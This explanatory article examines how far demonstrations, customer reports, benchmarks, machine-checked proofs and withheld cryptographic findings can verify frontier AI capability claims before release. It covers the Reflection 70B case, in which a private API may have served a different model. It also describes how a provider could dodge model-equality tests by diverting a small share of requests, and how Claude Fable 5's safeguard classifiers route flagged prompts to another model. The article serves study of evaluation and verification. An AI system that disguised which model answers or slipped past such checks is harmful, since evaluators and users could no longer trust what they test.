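# Can private demonstrations and customer reports verify a frontier AI model's capabilities before release?

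## What can count as evidence before a model is released

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it is at most a year behind the best results on a wide range of capability tests, so a model can lose that status as newer ones are released. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure found in legislation, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The threshold is 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in California's SB 53.

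Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google introduce a new frontier model with capability claims, which state what kinds of task the model can do and how well. Sometimes they publish these claims before the public can use the model. Before release, readers have the developer's own scores and demonstrations, reports from customers with early access, and perhaps a test by an outside body. Whether any of this evidence can verify a claim depends mostly on how it was produced, and announcements often leave that out.

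### Who has to judge an unreleased model

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model and test it. The leading developers keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers. Everyone else has to use the model through the developer's service, and before release the developer gives access to few people or none. Some models never become more widely available. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer may use a system only inside the company or offer it only to certain customers, and that tests of the company's public products then reveal little about it. Their survey of outside testing as of December 2025 found that most evaluators had only the access of ordinary users.

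Governments are gaining access to models before release. On May 5, 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before deployment, according to Forbes' *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* (2026). The center's British counterpart was already running such tests in 2024.

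People who must judge a model without such access want different things from the evidence, so a result that is useful to one can be nearly useless to another. A company choosing a supplier wants to know how the model performs on its own tasks. The US standards agency NIST, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. Investors want to know whether the developer has pulled ahead of its rivals, and a government may want to know whether the model crosses some threshold of danger. Journalists have the least time and may have to decide within hours whether to print the developer's claim as a fact or as a quotation.

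### Six kinds of evidence

The evidence that reaches these readers comes in six kinds. Apart from GPQA, a real test, the examples are invented.

| Kind | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A result or live showing that the developer selects and presents | A video shows the model building a working web browser in one session |
| Customer report | An account, by a company or person with access, of how the model did in their own work | A bank's head of engineering writes that the model finished a software migration in days |
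| Enterprise trial | An organisation's test of the model on its own tasks, with or without a comparison group | An insurer gives the model to half of its claims handlers for a month and compares the two halves |
| Third-party evaluation | A test run by a body other than the developer, whoever pays for it | A government institute sets the model hacking exercises two weeks before release |
| Public benchmark | A published, fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models | GPQA poses 448 graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice form |
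| Self-reported result | A score that the developer measured and published itself | The developer announces 92% on GPQA from its own run |

These kinds of evidence overlap. A benchmark score is also a self-reported result when the developer ran the benchmark, so readers can conclude little from a score alone until they know who produced it. An outside assessor may not have run any new tests. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the large developers' industry association, lists "confirmation" among the functions of third-party assessment, meaning that the outsider examines how the developer carried out its own tests. Enterprise trials also vary. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) sets out a four-stage method for designing a test around an organisation's own goals. If an organisation writes up its impressions without designing a test, the result is a customer report.

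### Matching the claim to the evidence

Brundage and colleagues use "verification" to mean confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, and "evaluation" to mean any activity that measures or characterises a system. Even a careful evaluation therefore does not verify a developer's claim if the claim was about something else.

In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose three steps for checking a claim: establish what is being claimed, establish what was tested, and ask whether the two match. They distinguish a criterion, which a test can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, from a construct, which no test measures directly, such as intelligence. Their example is GPQA, a test on which experts with doctorates answer about 65% of the questions correctly. A very high score would largely support the claim that a model can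 answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It would give weaker support to a claim about specialised science in general, because the test covers only three sciences and has no open-ended questions. It would mostly fail to support a claim of general graduate-level reasoning, because the test would have to cover more types of reasoning, agree with other established tests, and predict performance on things like logic puzzles or philosophy. The researchers describe these ratings as subjective, and another reader might be more generous about the second claim. But checking the score would not expose an overstated claim, because the score is correct in all three cases.

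Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that the strength of a published claim should depend on who can check the evidence. If anyone can rerun the test, the claim gets full empirical support. If only a confidential panel or approved auditors can see the material, it gets strong but qualified support. If nobody outside the developer can see it, the claim may appear as context but cannot justify a conclusion such as "below threshold". They wrote the rule for safety claims in conference papers, but its logic isn't specific to safety. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that many details are legitimately confidential. Developers can keep such details from the public and still get strong but qualified support for their claims, but only if they let a panel or auditors see the material.

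### Five questions to ask of any result

1. Which model took the test?
2. Under what conditions did it work: what harness, what computing budget, how many attempts?
3. Who chose the tasks and the results shown?
4. Who could publish an unfavourable finding?
5. Compared with what?

Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during and after training, and several may carry the same public name, so the name alone does not identify which one was tested. Mix-ups are especially likely in tests before release, because the final version may not exist yet. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), Britain's AI Security Institute considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which would be available earlier and similar to the one the developer would release. It called the definition of "similar" an open scientific question. The same checkpoint can also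 perform differently depending on who serves it. In its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, warns that providers may reduce the amount of text a model can take in or store its weights at lower precision. It tells evaluators to record the model version, the provider and the settings.

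The harness, which evaluators also call a scaffold, is the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and repeated attempts. It can change a score a great deal without any change to the model, and so can the amount of computation the model may use for reasoning before it answers. For example, if a model solves a task one time in five, giving it ten independent attempts raises its chance of solving the task at least once to 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Reporting either 20% or 89% would be honest, provided that the 89% figure is reported with the number of attempts and that somebody can tell which attempt succeeded.

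Evaluators overstate what a model can do if they tune their prompts on the same questions they report results on. As a starting point, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and keeping the rest for the final score. Outside evaluators are especially at risk of understating what a model can do, because with a clumsy harness and a few days of access they may report a low score that reflects the harness. A disappointing outside test therefore does not automatically refute the developer's claims. Published reports often make it hard to tell whether the harness caused a low score. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scored twelve papers that introduced tests of AI agents (models that work through tasks with tools) on how much they disclosed about their own runs. The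 average was 0.38 out of 1, against 0.66 for older kinds of benchmark. None of the twelve fully specified its harness, and none reported cost.

The developer chooses the tasks in a demonstration and may have selected them from many attempts. Benchmark tasks are fixed, but the developer may still decide which benchmarks to report, and that choice is less visible. Contamination, a model's exposure to test questions or answers during training, also inflates benchmark scores because the model can recall answers it could not have worked out. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index found no major developer that adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its test data.

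The usual defence is a held-out test, whose questions the developer has not seen. NIST has begun one such programme, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, in which developers volunteer models for testing on unseen data in a closed environment. Its first tasks involve image analysis. A test is not held-out if the developer owns the questions or has a copy of them, even if they have been kept off the public internet.

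Permission to publish deserves more attention than it gets. Brundage and colleagues found that outside evaluators typically work under custom, confidential contracts, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. Evaluators also depend on the developer's goodwill for future access, and sometimes for money. If good results are published and bad ones are not, the overall picture can be wrong even when every published statement is true. The AI Security Institute writes down its methods, its scoring rules and the form its findings will take before it receives a model. This practice, known as preregistration, stops evaluators from reshaping a test once they see the results, but it doesn't give them the right to publish. Canada's industry department, ISED, accepts in *What information should AI evaluators share?*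 that evaluators should withhold details that could enable misuse, compromise safety or spoil the test, but it doesn't list embarrassment to the developer as a reason.

Results need a comparison, but a comparison can mislead even when every number in it is correct. *From Output Quality to Auditability* (2026) gives an illustrative case in which an AI agent reports a score of 58.1 on a mathematics test, up from a baseline of 52.3. Both scores are accurate, but the agent measured the new method on one version of the test and the baseline on another, so the 5.8-point gain doesn't show that the new method is better. A reviewer who reruns the new method will get 58.1 again and may miss the problem. When a model is compared with people, the AI Security Institute asks whether they had internet access, how much time they had, how expert they were, and whether they had any reason to try hard. A customer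 who reports that work went twice as fast also needs to say whether that means twice as fast as with the previous model or as staff working without AI.

### How far a piece of evidence should move a reader

Probability theory gives a rule for weighing evidence of any kind:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. When the evidence is equally probable either way, the ratio is 1 and the reader's odds should not change.

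Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model can do what its developer says, and the launch announcement includes a glowing customer testimonial. In this example, which uses invented numbers, such a testimonial would appear 95% of the time if the claim were true. It would still appear 80% of the time if the claim were false, because a developer with many early testers can nearly always find a happy one. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19, which changes the reader's odds from even to 1.19 to 1. Even a sincere testimonial would therefore raise the probability only from 50% to about 54%.

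Now suppose the model instead passes a held-out test that it would pass 90% of the time if the claim is true and 5% of the time if the claim is false. The ratio is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, and the probability rises to about 95%. It would take seventeen independent testimonials to raise it that far. The testimonials in an announcement are not independent, because the same developer picked them all from a pool whose size it may not reveal, so the tenth may add almost nothing to the first nine.

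A missing testimonial can be more informative than a favorable one. On the same invented numbers, a testimonial is four times as likely to be missing if the claim is false (20%) as if it is true (5%), so a reader who finds none should lower their confidence in the claim from 50% to 20%. The result also depends on the prior, which might be only 10% for a claim far ahead of the previous trend. The testimonial would then raise it to about 12%, and the held-out test to about 67%.

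Nobody knows these probabilities for an actual launch, so a buyer cannot rely on the calculated result. The calculation is more useful for showing what to check. Most of the five questions concern the ratio's denominator, the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim were false. If contamination would let a weak model pass the test 40% of the time instead of 5%, the ratio falls from 18 to 2.25 and the reader ends up 69% confident in the claim, even though the reported score is the same. The ratio also depends on the claim. A high GPQA score might justify a large ratio for "answers multiple-choice questions in three sciences" but one not far above 1 for "reasons like a scientist".

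### How many published claims can anyone check?

*From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, 2026) tested how often developers publish enough information for outsiders to check their claims. It audited 61 claims about performance, safety and reliability from 16 public documents by 12 model developers. It assessed whether a reader could validate each claim using only the information released alongside it, and scored the claims on a custom six-field rubric for reproducibility. Only 21% of the claims, about 13, were directly verifiable.

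The main causes of failure were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test protocol, and missing access to the context in which the evaluation took place. A developer could fix the first two by writing a narrower claim and listing the test settings. Chaudhury proposes a disclosure standard aimed at these failures, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026) would automate part of the check by flagging any published result that lacks even one of the fields needed to rerun it. Missing access is harder to fix, because outsiders cannot run a test on an unreleased model even when the test is fully described.

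Chaudhury presents the audit that produced the 21% figure as a proof of concept, and it covered only 61 claims. Even if those claims had been a random sample, sampling error alone would give a range of roughly 13% to 33%. The figure also depends on a rubric created for the audit, and it combines claims about safety with claims about capability. Most importantly, the audit measured whether readers could check the claims, not how many were false, so a claim that fails the rubric may well be true.

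Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, a larger audit that used a different standard, reported more favorable results. It rated 412 safety, evaluation and alignment claims on a three-point scale. The claims came from 68 model cards, the descriptions that developers attach to models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, and from 24 reports by HELM, a public benchmarking project. The audit rated 38.1% of the claims as well supported, 20.1% as unsubstantiated and the rest in between. Safety claims were well supported less often than the others, at 26.3%. Because the two audits examined different documents and applied different standards, the difference between 21% and 38% does not show improvement or decline.

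## Demonstrated results: competition proofs and the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Outsiders can sometimes check what a model produced even when they have no access to the model. A mathematical proof is the clearest case, because its correctness depends only on the written steps, which a reader who distrusts the developer can still check. Since mid-2025, developers have often used such results to show what their unreleased models can do.

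### The Olympiad gold medals of July 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest in which secondary-school students write full proofs for six problems, each worth seven points. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental, unreleased model had solved five of that year's six problems. Its score of 35 out of 42 was the minimum for a gold medal. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score for an advanced version of its Gemini model.

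OpenAI recruited three former medallists to grade its model's proofs. Google DeepMind gave its proofs to the Olympiad's official coordinators, who marked them by the same criteria as the students' work. The official marking is better evidence for the score, because graders have to decide how many points to deduct for a small gap in an argument, and OpenAI chose its own graders. One point less would have meant silver instead of gold. But OpenAI also published the proofs, so any mathematician could mark them again.

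Neither set of graders could establish how the models had produced the proofs. Both companies said their models had kept to the students' time limit, but outsiders could not check this. Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, said at the time that the organisers could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing they had used and whether people had helped the models.

AI has since gone far beyond school competitions. Binder (2026) reports in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months of 2026. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. There is now little reason to doubt that language models can reach gold-medal standard. But OpenAI's claim was about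 one model working under exam conditions in July 2025, and the success of later models can't confirm what that model did.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Unlike olympiad problems, research problems often have no known solutions and few qualified markers. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge that leading mathematicians had set from their own fields. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish for such problems without expert review.

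The programming language Lean removes most of this difficulty. A mathematician or a model writes the theorem as a formal statement and the proof as a series of steps. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and what came before, and rejects the whole proof if one step fails. Anyone can download the files and run the check without having access to the model or understanding the argument.

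OpenAI has published many of its 2026 results in this form. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, came with a Lean proof of each result. An internal version of Astra, which OpenAI called its next major model, produced the results. In October, OpenAI released hundreds more results, many with Lean versions. Later that month, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The model found the proof on October 18, and a Lean version existed the next day.

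On November 24, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. This means the fastest possible method for multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers) takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2.

Outsiders have checked this work, so readers can accept that the exponent is 9/4 without trusting OpenAI. OpenAI published the faster multiplication method in October, before it had the proof that no better one exists. Within weeks the computer scientist Amir Shpilka wrote his own account of the method, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026). For the November proof, Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes a rebuild of OpenAI's Lean files from scratch. The auditors ran the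 result through two separate checking programs, one in C++ and the other in Rust, and both accepted it.

Readers still have to check that the formal statement matches the announcement. *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, warns that a Lean proof is very sensitive to how its author formulated the theorem, and that checking the formulation often takes a human expert. If the Lean file defined "exponent" wrongly, for example, the kernel would accept a correct proof of a different statement from the one announced.

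The Lean proof may also cover less than the preprint. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes the machine-checked proof as partial, and the audit by Go Check Yourself helps show what is missing. Lean has checked the exponent itself. The preprint also discusses how hard it is for a computer to tell whether a list contains duplicates, and for that problem OpenAI's Lean files cover one restricted kind of computation but leave out the general circuits that computer scientists care about more.

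Six papers that OpenAI posted in early December have a similar gap. They concern shapes that match the four-dimensional sphere in topology but not in smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted the proof for one such shape, while the papers claim that infinitely many exist. One is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, so the main result stands. People still need to check the claim that there are infinitely many.

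Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show whether the result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found published solutions that the keeper of the problem list didn't know about. The mathematics was correct, but OpenAI had presented evidence that the model could search the literature as evidence that it could make discoveries.

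OpenAI now describes its manuscripts as "raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organise groups to work out what the results mean. The description seems fair, because the proofs are very strong evidence that the models can find correct arguments for hard problems, but much weaker evidence that the models can explain those arguments or show how they fit into their field.

### How many attempts lie behind a success

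A correct proof shows that a model succeeded once, but not how often it fails. If a model has probability p of succeeding on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A model that succeeds 1% of the time therefore has about a 95% chance of producing at least one success in 300 attempts for the developer to show.

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 300 attempts |
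|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A reader who sees only the success cannot tell which row the model belongs in. The same calculation applies whether the developer tries one problem 300 times or 300 problems once each.

OpenAI's August announcement didn't say how many problems the model had failed to solve, as Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, pointed out. By September, theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a social network for mathematicians, was passing on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get its ten solutions, a success rate of 2%. Nobody has confirmed the rumour and it shouldn't count for much, but outsiders had no better evidence of the success rate.

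In October OpenAI disclosed more. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised statistics on attempted problems, ten summaries of the model's reasoning, and estimates of the computing used. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). If "hundreds" means anything from 200 to 900, and each finding settles one problem, the model succeeded on between 5% and 23% of them. This success rate is far more useful than a list of successes, although it depends on which problems OpenAI chose.

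Even a known success rate can be consistent with two quite different models. Suppose a model solves 10% of a set of problems with one attempt at each. It might have a 10% chance on every problem, in which case more attempts would eventually solve nearly all of them. Or it might solve a tenth of the problems every time and the rest never, in which case more attempts wouldn't help. Only repeated attempts at the same problems can show which is true.

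The research group Epoch AI has built a benchmark of open problems that measures the success rate directly. Its agent gets one attempt at each problem and has to stop after spending $300 or working for 72 hours. Lean checks the answers. Epoch AI fixes the problems and the budget in advance and counts the failures, so it can report a success rate, which a demonstration's examples alone can't provide.

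A low success rate matters less when software can reject the failures. In mathematics, Lean rejects failed proofs automatically, so a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts may be worth running a hundred times. A bank that uses the same model to rewrite its payment software has no such checker, so its staff would have to read a hundred plausible attempts to find the good one, and they might pick a bad one.

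The cost per solution also depends on whether failed attempts are counted. OpenAI said the tokens (the units of text it charges for) needed to find its ten August solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total, or $200 per solution. Willison, a careful reader, took the same announcement to mean $2,000 per problem, ten times as much. OpenAI's wording seems to cover only the solved problems. If the rumour of 500 attempts were true and each failure cost as much as a success, the whole exercise would have cost $100,000, or $10,000 per solution. OpenAI reported that the average October result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chatbot subscription.

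Human help is harder to measure. OpenAI disclosed in August that people had worked with the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts. In October it said most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. A proof looks the same whether the model had the main idea or a mathematician typed it into the prompt, so a reader can check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis line by line and still not learn how much of it came from Alpöge.

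The proofs are still strong evidence that a model can sometimes do research mathematics. Selection among many attempts is a serious problem when a weak model could succeed by luck, as on a multiple-choice question. But a weak model would not find a proof of the local smoothing conjecture by luck in 300 attempts, or even in 300 million. Unless people supplied the ideas, one such proof is nearly decisive evidence that the model can do this kind of work, though it doesn't show how reliably or cheaply.

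The published output in all these cases was genuine, unlike Google's December 2023 launch video for Gemini. Google made the video by giving the model still images and written prompts, some with hints, and editing the result into a spoken conversation. The video appeared to show the model watching a person's hands and chatting aloud in real time. Google's note under it disclosed only that the company had cut delays and shortened answers. Viewers could not discover the rest from the video itself, whereas readers can check a published proof for faulty steps.

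### The weaknesses that outsiders cannot examine

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer algorithms that should withstand quantum computers.

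Anthropic had handled an earlier discovery differently. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* named the two algorithms that the company's researchers had attacked with the model Claude Mythos Preview: HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so Anthropic could describe both. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* explains that the HAWK attack is extremely easy to verify, because Anthropic can hand over the code and let anyone watch it recover a secret key. It calls the AES result harder to check, because that result only speeds up an attack.

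The December findings concern cryptography now in use, so the companies have a good reason not to hand over code. Verifying the claim therefore depends on who outside the companies has seen enough to judge it.

On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US offices announced that American AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The offices, in consultation with the companies, assessed that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". They did not say whether government cryptographers had reproduced the findings.

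Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. On December 3, the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He confirmed that it concerned algorithms in current use, but would not name them or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. He referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA.

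NIST (2026) said on the same day that it had assessed "recent research results reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Anthropic had published separate papers that week on the mathematics behind some of those standards, and the companies say the withheld weaknesses are unrelated to them. NIST's statement is therefore not evidence for or against the weaknesses in the older cryptography.

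Whitehouse's confirmation is the best outside evidence and should carry real weight, because a national agency with its own cryptographers would have little to gain from calling a false result valid. The companies are also moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, which they would be unlikely to do if the weakness did not exist. The British agency has kept its own timetable, with a 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems, but that timetable already assumed that the older algorithms would have to be replaced.

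The public has good grounds to believe that a new weakness exists, but much less evidence about what the models did. The companies wrote that their researchers found the weaknesses while testing models, which could describe a model working alone overnight or a team of specialists using a model as an assistant. Whitehouse vouched for the discovery but left others to explain how it was made. The companies also didn't say whether they had found the same weakness. If they had, it would suggest that the ability is common to the strongest current models rather than a fluke of one project.

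The seriousness of the findings is equally uncertain. Neither the companies nor the US government has said whether the discoveries merely weaken some of the mathematical assumptions behind the affected standards or break those standards completely (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). These would be very different achievements as evidence of capability. Without details, people online speculated that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being exposed.

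In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) argues that the government should brief cryptographers and let them talk. Independent experts could then report how serious the findings are without publishing an attack. Under the rule Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed for safety claims, such a review would give the companies' claim strong but qualified support. Soghoian also points to a Reuters report that the NSA has already made the companies stop their AI research on cryptography. If the report is correct, a second demonstration is unlikely soon.

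### Proving later what a developer knew earlier

A developer that keeps a result secret can still commit to it publicly by publishing a hash of it. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to construct a second file that gives the same string.

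The developer writes up its finding, adds random characters to the file, computes the file's hash and publishes only the hash. The random characters stop outsiders from guessing the contents, hashing each guess and looking for a match. When the danger has passed, the developer publishes the file itself. Anyone can then hash the file, and if the result matches the published hash, the file existed when the developer published the hash and nobody has altered it since.

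Anthropic used this method in April 2026 for software flaws that Mythos Preview had found but Anthropic could not yet disclose. The method suits such flaws well because the developer can reveal the details once the software's maintainers have fixed the flaws. The joint statement of December 5 includes no hash. A hash would have let the companies prove later that they had the results by that date, without revealing anything about the methods.

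Until the developer publishes the file, a hash is no evidence that the finding is real, because it doesn't show what the file contains. Even afterwards, it proves only that the file existed when the hash was published, and readers still have to judge whether the finding is correct and whether a model or a person made it. A developer could also still report results selectively, by publishing a hundred hashes, each for a different speculative result, and later releasing only the three files that turned out to be right. But readers could at least count the 97 hashes whose files were never released, whereas they can't count failed attempts that a developer never mentions.

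## Reflection 70B and Claude Fable 5: which model answered the test?

A benchmark score describes only the model that produced the answers, so evaluators need to know which model that was, whereas a mathematician can check a proof without knowing which model wrote it. Evaluators usually reach an unreleased model through an API, which sends their prompts to the developer's servers and returns the answers, so they normally have to rely on the developer to tell them which model they are testing.

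### Reflection 70B and its private API

On September 5, 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the small New York startup HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as "the world's top open-source model". It was a modified version of Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights Meta had published. Shumer credited reflection tuning, a method that trains a model to look for mistakes in its first answer and correct them before replying. According to The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024), he claimed the model beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on several benchmarks and could compete with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. HyperWrite put the weights on Hugging Face, so outsiders could test the claim.

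On September 7, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reported its own results for the published weights on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. They scored the same as the older Llama 3 70B and well below Llama 3.1 70B, the model Shumer had said he started from. Shumer answered that the upload to Hugging Face had gone wrong and mixed the weights of several models. He said HyperWrite's internal version performed better.

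He then gave selected testers access to that version through a private API. Artificial Analysis found its performance impressive, though below the original claims. The company added that it was "not able to independently verify exactly what we were testing" (VentureBeat, 2024). It also asked why HyperWrite would publish a different version from the one behind the API, and why it was holding back the better weights. HyperWrite uploaded new weights, but Artificial Analysis said these also did significantly worse than the private API, in a statement Enigrand reposted on Hugging Face in *Third party evaluation on this so-called "LLM"*.

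The higher score accurately measured the model that answered the questions. The API could have been running the promised model with undamaged weights, running another model the developers had trained, or passing the questions to another company's model. A strong score was likely in each case, so it couldn't show which model had answered.

Users soon suspected that the API was passing questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some answers said that the model was Claude, and others left out the word "Claude" where it belonged. Users also noticed signs that the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens before a model reads it, was not Llama's. An answer that calls the model Claude is weak evidence, because Reflection 70B was trained on synthetic data, and a model trained on text that Claude wrote may call itself Claude. The signs of a different tokenizer are stronger evidence, because developers who retrain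 a Llama model normally keep its tokenizer, whatever text they train it on.

The API ran on the servers of Glaive, the startup that had supplied the training data and in which Shumer had made a small investment. Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, denied that he had ever served another provider's model. He also said on September 10 that he had so far failed to reproduce the scores he had given Shumer. In early October he published a post-mortem along with the weights, the training data, and the training and test code. He had found a bug in how the test code handled responses from an external API, and said it had inflated some scores, including those on the two mathematics tests. VentureBeat (2024) later reported both sets of results.

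| Benchmark | Announced in September | Post-mortem in October | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.9% | 90.94% | +1.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 55.3% | 55.6% | +0.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 91% | 89.02% | −2.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 79.7% | 70.8% | −8.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.2% | 95.22% | −4.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.13% | 87.63% | −2.5 |

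Chaudhary's explanation fits these numbers fairly well, since the two mathematics scores fell the most. He said he had reproduced all but two of the original results. Yuchen Jin, whose company Hyperbolic Labs had worked to host the model, objected that at least four had changed. They disagreed partly about what counts as reproducing a score. HumanEval's two-point drop, for example, is only about three of its 164 problems. Chaudhary also published the weights and code, so critics could rerun the tests and show any errors in his results.

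But weights published in October cannot show what the private API was serving in early September. A Reddit user pointed out that a month was long enough to train a new model that would also sometimes call itself Claude. Nobody has shown that this happened, and Chaudhary said that some of the strange behaviour could be reproduced without using Claude or filtering words. It is still unclear which model Artificial Analysis tested.

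Chaudhary also said that Shumer had no access to the code or servers behind the API. If so, Shumer was vouching for a model that he, like the testers he had invited, could not inspect. He later conceded that the model had not reached the scores he announced.

Outsiders discovered the problem within two days only because HyperWrite had published weights they could run. If Reflection 70B had been a closed model, they could have tested only the private API, and the independent evidence would have been one impressive score.

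### Recognising a model by its answers

Researchers have developed more exact versions of the tests that Reflection users improvised. Gao, Liang and Guestrin, in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), compare two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from the API and one from a trusted copy of the model. If the same model wrote both sets, an answer should resemble those in the other set about as closely as those in its own. The tester measures the gap between these two similarities. To see how large a gap chance alone would produce, the tester can pool the answers, then repeatedly split them at random into two new sets and measure the gap again.

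With about ten answers per prompt, the method had a median 77% chance of detecting the alterations that Gao and colleagues tried. They then applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and eleven gave answers that differed measurably from those of Meta's own weights. Such a difference need not mean fraud, since a provider may have stored the weights at lower precision to save money.

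A provider can make a swap much harder to detect by sending only some requests to the other model. If it diverts a random share q of requests, the measured distance between the two sets of answers is proportional to q, and the number of answers needed to detect the swap grows roughly as 1/q². Diverting a tenth of requests means the tester needs about a hundred times as many answers. Cai and colleagues found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that text-only tests have trouble detecting random swaps and lower-precision copies. Tests work better when the API also returns the probability the model gave each token, but many APIs don't.

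Only the developer has a trusted copy of an unreleased model, so nobody else can use these methods to confirm its identity. Testers who suspect that a particular public model is answering instead can still check. In September 2024, for example, anyone could query Claude 3.5 Sonnet and compare its answers with those from the Reflection API. Testers can also save a model's answers and compare them later with those of the released version. This would have been useful for OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama 4, whose tested and released versions differed. A mismatch wouldn't show whether the developer had swapped models to improve its score or had continued training.

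### Claude Fable 5 and its disclosed substitute

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it disclosed that safeguards pass queries on some topics to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, which answers instead (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It offered Fable 5's underlying model, with safeguards lifted in some areas, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers under the name Claude Mythos 5.

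*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how the screening of prompts sent to Claude Fable 5 affected outside tests. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, checked each prompt for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or the engineering of AI models. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts. Customers using the API got a refusal unless they had switched on a fallback that sent the prompt to Opus 4.8.

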